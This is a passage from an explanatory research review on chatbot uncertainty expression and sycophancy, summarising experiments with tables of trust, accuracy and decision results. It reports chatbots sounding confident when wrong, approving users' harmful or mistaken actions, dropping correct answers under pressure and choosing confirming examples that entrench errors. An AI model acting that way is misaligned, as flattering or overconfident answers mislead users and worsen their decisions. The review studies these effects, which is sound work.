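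OpenAI's larger models also rarely signalled uncertainty in a puzzle task from *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). A person tells the model which of 24 similar pieces to place, and the description often fits more than one. GPT-5 asked for clarification after 16.7% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-4.1 after 3.5%. All three hedged less than 1% of the time, although between a third and a half of the pieces they placed were wrong.

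### Readers hear plain statements as confident

Earlier research had found the same reluctance in older models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports 2023 tests of nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families on 284 exam questions. Only about 5% of answers to the basic prompt included any expression of certainty or doubt. When prompts encouraged such expressions, the models sounded sure in 20% of answers and unsure in 14%, and 47% of the sure-sounding answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues trace part of the problem to training on human preferences.

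They also tested how people interpret these expressions. Twenty-five participants saw questions about obscure capital cities, along with only the opening words of answers from a fictional assistant called Marvin. For each question, they decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after confident openings and after plain ones such as "The answer is". After an opening such as "I'm not sure", they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A chatbot can therefore sound sure of a guess just by leaving out hedges.

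Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds in which they saw whole answers and learned each time whether their decision had been right. When Marvin hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, people decided correctly 97% of the time. In another group, Marvin worded five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. People decided correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time after Marvin's wording became reliable. When Marvin instead hedged five right answers, the figure fell to 66% but then recovered to 98%. Early overconfidence seems to harm people's decisions for longer than unnecessary hedging does, though the groups were small and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

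### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on 404 Americans, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the answers, regardless of whether they were right. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

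First-person hedges cut agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant (77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy). People with no AI help had the highest accuracy, 74.2%, which is less surprising given how often the AI was wrong.

First-person hedges also made people want to use the system less, with ratings falling from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change how trustworthy people thought it was. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot may therefore have a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they worked best.

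The hedges were random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They still raised accuracy, probably because they prompted participants to check answers elsewhere, which can expose errors. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of answers with a hedge and 23.0% of answers without one.

Kim and colleagues also split the results by whether the AI was right. The table shows acceptance rates converted from their estimates. It also includes d′, which is higher when people are better at telling right answers from wrong, and c, which is lower when people accept answers more readily.

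| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, answer without hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, answer with hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, answer without hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, answer with hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

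Within each group, a hedge made people less willing to accept the answer but not clearly better at judging it. The first-person group was better at judging even the unhedged answers than the group that saw no hedges. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with every answer, but the analysis was exploratory and the groups may have differed by chance.

Poelitz and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that hedges do not improve accuracy. That fits the comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within a group, but the first-person group as a whole was significantly more accurate than the group without hedges. In its design advice page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, Microsoft now suggests first-person hedges to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

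### Hedges placed on errors

Poelitz and colleagues recruited 210 adults in the United Kingdom to judge recorded puzzle sessions. In each recording, a person who couldn't see the board told GPT-4.1 which piece to place, and GPT-4.1 replied that it had done so. Participants judged from that person's viewpoint whether GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece and whether they would accept the move or step in. GPT-4.1 chose the right piece in only about 36% of these turns.

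Each participant saw one of five versions, as the table shows. The d′ and c values are again calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Message plus exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Description plus hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 | −0.14 |
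| Description plus hedges based on the model's confidence | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Original message with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 | 0.07 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. An exact description of the chosen piece helped because they could compare it with the instruction. Hedges helped further when the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, added them to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%, and people did about as well overall as those who could see the board.

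No real system could place hedges this way, because it would have to know its own errors. Poelitz and colleagues therefore tested a version that a real system could use. They asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one, and measured how widely it spread those probabilities using entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

The researchers added a hedge when H exceeded 1.34, slightly less than the uncertainty of an even choice between four pieces. Acceptance of the wrong moves flagged by this rule fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. Acceptance of the right moves it flagged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, but there were only 13 of these, and the researchers did not test that drop separately.

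Both versions with hedges made people about equally cautious, with almost the same values of c. But d′ was 0.98 when the hedges fell only on errors and 0.25 when their placement depended on the model's confidence. The version based on confidence was also worse than a description with no hedges.

However, the comparison tested the model under unfavorable conditions. Of the 42 moves the rule flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all the moves in the study were wrong, so choosing moves at random would have done nearly as well. The model's stated probabilities separated right from wrong moves with an AUROC of 0.65 across the full set of recordings, but 0.5 on the moves in this study. A system that was better at predicting its own errors could produce more useful hedges. Participants also had no way to check a move independently, so a hedge could not help them as it may have helped people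 who could search the web.

### How accurate do hedges need to be?

A simple calculation shows when hedges help readers who cannot check. Suppose a hedge makes readers reject an extra 20% of the answers that contain it, whether those answers are right or wrong. If it appears on ten wrong answers and five right ones, readers reject two more wrong answers and one more right one, which is a net gain. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, hedges help when

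share of hedged answers that are wrong > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If rejecting a correct answer is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, rejecting hedged answers helps readers only when more than half of those answers are wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as harmful, it helps when more than a quarter are wrong.

The models that Sadi and colleagues tested pass the stricter test, because 64% of their hedged answers were wrong. That share was high partly because the models were wrong on about 44% of all the questions they answered. The more accurate a chatbot is, the better targeted its hedges have to be to be worth having. A chatbot that hedged wrong and right answers at the same rates as these models, but got 80 of 100 questions right, would hedge about five of its 20 wrong answers and nine of its 80 right ones. Only about 36% of its hedged answers would be wrong, so the hedges would help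 only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

The calculation assumes that readers react the same way to hedges on right and wrong answers. If they respond by checking, a hedge on a right answer takes some of their time but doesn't necessarily lead them to reject it.

Visual markers of uncertainty can also have unintended effects. Li and Aral's orange highlighting lowered trust. But in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces, raised agreement with the AI without helping people detect errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

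### Training models to match their words to their confidence

To make a model hedge in the right places, developers first need an estimate of its confidence. A common method is to ask the same question several times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original one:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all new answers)

If a model answers the same question ten more times and three of the new answers contradict a statement in its original answer, its confidence in that statement is 0.7. Researchers can then check whether the original wording conveys about that much confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) introduced a measure that penalises both too much hedging and too little, and found that models did poorly on it.

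A model may not use a hedging phrase consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) measured the average confidence behind phrases such as "I think" for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For GPT-5, a phrase's average on one set predicted the model's confidence on similar questions with an error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error was 0.26 on a different set. A reader who learns what "I think" means in a chatbot's answers about history may therefore misjudge it in answers about medicine.

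A model can have trouble choosing a suitable phrase even when it has the numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts and asked them to pick one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how uncertain the forecast was. A score near 1 meant that the phrases followed the order of the numbers and covered the available range. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. Most answers used phrases such as "somewhat certain". GPT-5.4's uncertainty score rose to 0.57 with a different measure of uncertainty, but giving the models summary figures instead of raw samples did not improve their choices.

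Developers have tried to teach models to hedge appropriately through special instructions and training examples. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better outputs. The model writes several answers to a question and gives each sentence a confidence score. It earns more reward when the scores match the confidence estimated from repeated answers, with further rewards for accuracy and format.

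The model also predicts what share of its scores will match. If an answer's scores match better than average, the training multiplies that part of its advantage over the other answers by 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If 90% of the scores match and the model predicted 40%, Z is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. A perfect prediction would make the multiplier 2. The training therefore favours answers in which the model both reports and assesses its confidence well. A second model then replaces the scores with suitable hedges and edits the text to read naturally.

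The table gives the average match between wording and confidence across ten sets of questions, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Before training | Special instructions | Training on examples | New method with hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Two small models did better at this task than the much larger GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.61 and 0.70 even with special instructions. The extra reward for self-assessment helped Qwen3 most. Before the scores were converted into hedges, Qwen3 averaged 0.83 with that reward and 0.51 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

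A model trained to match its words to its confidence can still be confident and wrong. If it repeats the same misconception every time, it will appear certain, and this method will train it to sound certain too. The method is better suited to errors like DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday, where inconsistent answers show that the model is guessing. After training, the Llama model was still right only 41% of the time on average.

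Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare the new hedges with those from training on examples. People preferred the new ones in at least 95% of comparisons for naturalness, helpfulness, variety and fit with the context. Liu and colleagues did not test whether readers accepted fewer wrong answers. The new hedges might have that effect, since Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence, but that study involved no training of this kind.

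## Do people trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them?

People usually trust a chatbot that agrees with them more than one that criticises them. It is less clear whether they also trust it more than a neutral one, because the best-known study did not include a neutral chatbot. Most of the experiments concern personal conflicts or political opinions, which have no agreed correct answers. In two small experiments, a chatbot agreed with people's factual mistakes. In one, people trusted it about as much as the comparison chatbot, and in the other they trusted it less.

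### Agreement, approval and flattery

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours. One is agreeing with a user's factual claim, such as the false claim that Nice is the capital of France.

A chatbot can also agree with users by approving of something they have done. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a person who asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish with them. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

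Flattery and warmth are matters of tone. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) give the example of a chatbot that responds to a worry about driverless cars with "That is a very thoughtful concern".

A chatbot can do one of these things without the others. If someone writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it contradicts their claim but approves of their action. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used prompts to make GPT-5.4 mini either mildly or strongly sycophantic. Both versions validated the user in 94% of replies to questions about social situations. But when a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer to a factual question, the mild version ended with the correct answer 45% of the time and the strong version only 9%. How often a chatbot validates users is therefore a poor guide to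 how easily it will give up a correct answer.

A chatbot is also sometimes right to agree with the user. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in which Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases. That figure includes cases where the user was right and the model dropped a wrong answer, which they call progressive sycophancy.

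### Approval of people's actions

The best-known study of approval, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They reported that the models did so 49% more often than people did.

On 3,027 requests for advice, the models approved 48% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the author to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time. The models also approved of 47% of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

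The 48% seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the chart shows each model's distance from a human rate of 39%. If so, the models approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people. But this rate covers only replies that took a clear side, and the typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 requests.

Another weakness of the Reddit figure is that Cheng and colleagues used only posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be at fault, so every disagreement with that verdict counted as sycophancy. Naveed and Fain used a fairer test of 1,591 pairs of posts describing the same conflict from opposite sides. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4 mini told both sides that they were not at fault in 25% of the pairs.

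Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a rewritten version that told them they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

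In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

The table shows how many points higher or lower people's ratings were with the approving chatbot than with the critical one. The rating scales run up to seven.

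| Rating | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
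| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. In the live chat, approval increased people's conviction that they were right by 25%, their intention to return by 13% and their trust by 8–9%. In every experiment, approval changed people's view of themselves much more than their view of the adviser.

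Participants' letters to the other person in the conflict showed a similar effect. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Cheng and colleagues also found that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

In the experiment on sources, people trusted the same advice less when it was labelled as AI rather than human, rating it 0.56 points lower for ability and 1.09 points lower for integrity. But the label did not significantly change how much approval strengthened their conviction that they were right. A warm style made no significant difference to their conviction either.

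Many participants described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In their October preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people mentioned objectivity about equally often after talking to either chatbot. The preprint covers two experiments, with 1,604 participants, because the researchers added a third, on human and AI sources, later. It gives the models' extra approval as 50%, compared with 49% in the later version. The main estimates from the two shared experiments are the same in both versions.

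All three experiments compared approval with condemnation, without a neutral chatbot or a group that used no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The difference in trust ratings could therefore mean that approval raised trust, criticism lowered it, or both. In the live chat, nobody established who had been in the right. The chatbot took its assigned side whatever had happened, so some of the people who became more convinced they were right may have been correct.

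### A reward for agreement or a penalty for criticism?

Naveed and Fain's results look more like a penalty. They had 200 people in the United States discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and social media moderation with GPT-5.4 mini. Participants used the model's ordinary form, one of two sycophantic forms or an "objective" form instructed to judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate and stay respectful.

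People rated their trust in the objective version at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also found the objective version the least respectful and least satisfying. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these ratings. In another experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked extra sycophancy less.

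However, the ordinary version already tended to agree with users. It matched their stated views 72–80% of the time on three sets of opinion questions, where a neutral model would average 50%, so people may already have been getting as much agreement as they wanted. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, not just its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed.

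Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, made a better neutral chatbot. GPT-4o wrote a reply without being told to take sides, and a second step removed any remaining approving language. In one of their studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one.

People rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), for validation (0.73) and for giving them confidence about what to do next (0.39). They did not rate it significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives. People seem to find agreement itself rewarding, mostly because it makes them feel supported.

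In another study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot as the one they would most like to continue with. They often explained that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

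Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues reported in Science may have come from the critical chatbot used for comparison, which could have led people to reconsider their own behaviour. In a further study of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral one did. The two studies used different measures, though, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

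### Political opinions

Agreement can also make a chatbot seem unbiased. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics, including gun control and abortion. The researchers told some chatbots to validate people's views and others to challenge them. Participants enjoyed the validating chatbots more and chose to talk to them more often. They also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the researchers had told both kinds to take a side.

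Iyer reports that conversations with the validating chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and made people 4.04 points more certain of them. The challenging chatbot made views 2.28 points less extreme than in the control condition. The researchers had not expected that standard GPT-4o, with no instruction to validate or challenge, would not significantly increase extremity. An ordinary chatbot may therefore affect political views less than one set up to agree.

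The third experiment separated validation from facts. People's views became more extreme with the validating chatbot than with the challenging one, but only when the chatbots provided facts. Enjoyment depended on validation, so what people liked about the sycophantic chatbot was not what changed their opinions. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that chatbots persuade people most when they make many factual claims.

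As in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, these changes of opinion are not necessarily mistakes. Rathje and colleagues' paper was still a preprint when Ibrahim and colleagues cited it in May 2026.

A chatbot that shares people's opinions can also influence what they ask it. Selective exposure is people's tendency to prefer information that supports what they already think. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 people research a controversial question, such as whether the US government should provide universal healthcare, and write a short essay about it. Some used a conventional search engine and others an AI search system, both drawing on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

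People who used the AI system asked more one-sided questions. In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues had the system express an opinion, and people's questions became even more one-sided when that opinion matched their own. This matters for trust because people who ask only one-sided questions give the system fewer chances to present information they don't want to hear.

### Agreement combined with praise

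Praise can make agreement look insincere. In Sun and Wang's experiment, 224 people discussed driverless cars with a version of GPT-4o. The chatbot first gave a balanced overview and asked for their opinion. It then either shifted to agree with them or continued to give both sides, and either praised them or kept a neutral tone.

Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

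| Tone | Stayed balanced | Moved to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Praise | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Agreeing made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral, but less authentic when it also gave praise. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal but become suspicious when two occur together. If they are right, agreement without praise would be more misleading than agreement with it, because fewer people would discount it.

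People also felt less irritated and less resistant when the chatbot changed its position to agree with them, and they felt more human contact when it praised them. Both reactions were associated with higher trust.

The evidence that the combination lowers trust is indirect, because it comes from a statistical model in which tone and agreement affect authenticity, and authenticity affects trust. People also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating how complimentary the chatbot was at 4.97 when it praised them and 4.81 when it didn't. The result for authenticity was only moderately strong (p = 0.033), so it needs repeating with more obvious praise.

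### What persists over three weeks

To test whether people get used to agreement or tire of it over repeated conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 adults in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The researchers chose situations in which the person's behaviour might be unwise, so that approval could do harm. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

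Throughout the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after talking to it, found it more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice than people who used the neutral one. Both groups felt increasingly understood by their chatbot, but this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but no more certain than people who used the neutral one. A chatbot that only avoids criticism may leave people as sure of themselves as one that actively agrees with them.

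People in the sycophantic group also became more inclined to seek advice from the chatbot, relative to friends and family. The gap between their inclination to consult people close to them and to consult the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. This difference appeared early and lasted until the end of the study. The researchers linked it to feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful, not to greater certainty.

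People in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. Sycophancy had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt others understood them. The differences in advice-seeking and social satisfaction were both small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues took their last measurements at the end of the three weeks, so the results don't show whether the effects would last after people stopped using the chatbot.

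### When the chatbot confirms a mistake

People may respond differently when a chatbot agrees with them about a fact than when it tells them they behaved well in a quarrel. They have little to check the judgment about the quarrel against, but they may discover a factual mistake when, for example, a repair fails or another source disagrees.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested chatbot agreement on a task with right and wrong solutions. They asked 24 students to improve two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, using a different chatbot for each program. When a student's question contained a misconception, one chatbot usually went along with it and the other usually corrected it. The two were about equally accurate on questions without misconceptions.

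Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, which was not significantly different from no improvement. They also relied on unhelpful advice more often with the agreeable chatbot. Yet they rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

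Agreement did not significantly raise trust in this experiment, and the bad advice did not lower it. With only 24 students, the researchers could easily have missed an increase as small as the 6–8% that Cheng and colleagues found for trust in the chatbot's ability. The difference in performance was large, which makes it harder to attribute to the small sample, but it did not show up in the students' ratings.

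*Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an earlier experiment with 100 people, found that participants trusted a chatbot less when it agreed with factual errors. Those whose chatbot did this during a task relied on it only 58% of the time, less than the comparison group relied on theirs. Their stated trust fell by the end of the task, while the comparison group's rose. People may penalise a chatbot for agreeing with a mistake only if they notice the mistake. That would reconcile the two results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

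A chatbot's tone can affect trust even when there is no user opinion for it to agree with. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one that gave the same answers but added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When the answer was wrong, the odds that people would agree with the chatbot were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.030). The estimated effect for right answers was almost as large but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore make people more willing to accept any answer, without affecting how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

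The warm chatbot did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, even on the questions it got wrong. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

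## Does an agreeable chatbot leave people more mistaken?

An agreeable chatbot can leave people surer of a wrong idea, but it doesn't always make their decisions worse. In one experiment, about 6% of people who used an ordinary chatbot worked out a simple number rule, compared with about 30% of those who saw random examples. In another, people's answers were slightly more accurate with a chatbot that favoured their first leanings than with no chatbot. These results can both be true because the experiments compared the chatbot with different things.

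### How true examples can mislead a careful reasoner

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that a chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false, just by choosing examples that fit what they already think. People who take those examples as independent evidence will grow surer of their idea, even if they reason perfectly.

Suppose someone sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to guess the rule behind them. They think two rules are equally likely: a narrow one, "even numbers that go up by two", and a broad one, "any three even numbers". The broad rule is the true one. Suppose also that 100 triples fit the broad rule and only ten of them fit the narrow one. A random draw would then produce 8-10-12 with a probability of 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the broad rule. Seeing 8-10-12 therefore multiplies the odds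 in favour of the narrow rule by ten:

belief in the narrow rule after n such triples = 10ⁿ ÷ (10ⁿ + 1)

That gives 91% after one triple and 99% after two.

This reasoning is sound only if the triples are random draws. If the person says "they go up by two" and the chatbot looks for a triple to match, it will offer 8-10-12 whichever rule is true, so the triple is no evidence for either. If the triples were drawn at random from those that fit the true rule, nine in ten would break the person's narrow rule, and a single one of those is enough to rule it out. Two random triples would both fit the narrow rule only once in 100 times.

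Batista and Griffiths also prove that such examples bring a group of people no nearer the truth on average:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is a possible rule, d₀ is the first evidence and d₁ is the chatbot's example. In the number game, half the people name the narrow rule, get a matching triple and become 91% sure of it. The other half name the broad rule. A tenth of them happen to get a triple that also fits the narrow rule and become just as sure of it, while the rest reject it. The average belief in the narrow rule is 0.55 × 10/11, or 50%, the same as at the start. Most people are now much more certain, but half of them began with the wrong rule and have become surer of it.

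### The number game with a chatbot

The game comes from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people proposed their own triples to test their guesses. Most proposed triples that fitted their guess, so they never found out it was too narrow.

Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version in which a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the triples. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone began with 2-4-6 and then saw two more triples. In each of the three rounds, they stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbots.

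| Chatbot | How it chose triples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the person's stated rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit the person's stated rule | 8.4% |
| Default | No instruction | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with the random one. Most people in the random group still failed to find the rule, but they doubted their guesses more. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one.

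The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on finding the rule. The difference in discovery between the default and random chatbots was large and statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the researchers had not planned that comparison. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, which was planned and is the most direct test of their theory, was not significant (p = 0.143). The default chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one (p = 0.043), but only in a test that looked for a difference in the predicted direction, and the ordinary 95% interval just includes zero.

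Batista and Griffiths describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent. But for discovery, they counted any difference of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is twice the default chatbot's success rate.

More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who were making no progress may have been more likely to leave, which would make the random group look more successful than it was. Even if 16% of that group left without giving a final rule, and none of them would have found it, the success rate would still be about 25%.

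The disconfirming chatbot's modest result is harder to explain. Perhaps a triple that breaks one narrow rule can suggest another. For someone who guessed "up by two", the researchers give 2-8-14 as a disconfirming example, but those numbers still go up in equal steps. Random triples would break more of these patterns at once.

### Biased examples or an agreeable tone?

The results suggest that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise did. Roughly 12 of about 100 people succeeded with the chatbot instructed to make them feel intelligent and correct, compared with roughly six of about 100 with the default one, but that difference could easily be chance. Both chatbots also chose their own triples, so the experiment did not separate the effect of tone from that of the examples. To do that, researchers would have to give everyone the same triples and vary only the praise.

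A debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of agreement. Students improved their programs far less with a chatbot that went along with their misconceptions than with one that corrected them. Both chatbots were polite, and the correcting one might open with "Great idea" before pointing out the mistake. Before and after each session, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their confidence shifted towards the right answers with the correcting chatbot, mostly on statements they had been wrong about, but did not shift significantly with the agreeable one. The number of statements they judged correctly did not differ significantly between the two chatbots.

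The agreeable chatbot therefore seems to have left misconceptions in place more than it created new ones. Students were about equally likely to ask questions containing misconceptions with either chatbot, and relied on both to a similar extent. But unlike an ordinary chatbot, the correcting one received a list of each student's misconceptions from a separate model with access to the solutions. Even then, one student dismissed an accurate correction and later rated the chatbot unreliable because of it.

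### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested chatbot advice on a much wider range of problems. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on people's preferences, such as how much money to give a stranger or invest in shares. Most of the decisions affected how much participants were paid.

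People first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chatbot, a default chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o and had instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one also had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The default chatbot was already sycophantic. To measure this, the researchers used an AI model to record which of 201 possible arguments came up in each conversation. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's side.

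The researchers then measured polarisation, which they define as the difference between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default chatbot moved both groups towards the middle and narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was at least marginally significant in only ten of them. The one marginally significant widening was in how much people would pay for coffee.

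The table gives each chatbot's effects compared with no chatbot, in standard deviations. The figures are adjusted for differences between tasks and between people, so some differ slightly from those in the text.

| Outcome | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Size of errors in tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |
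| Certainty in tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
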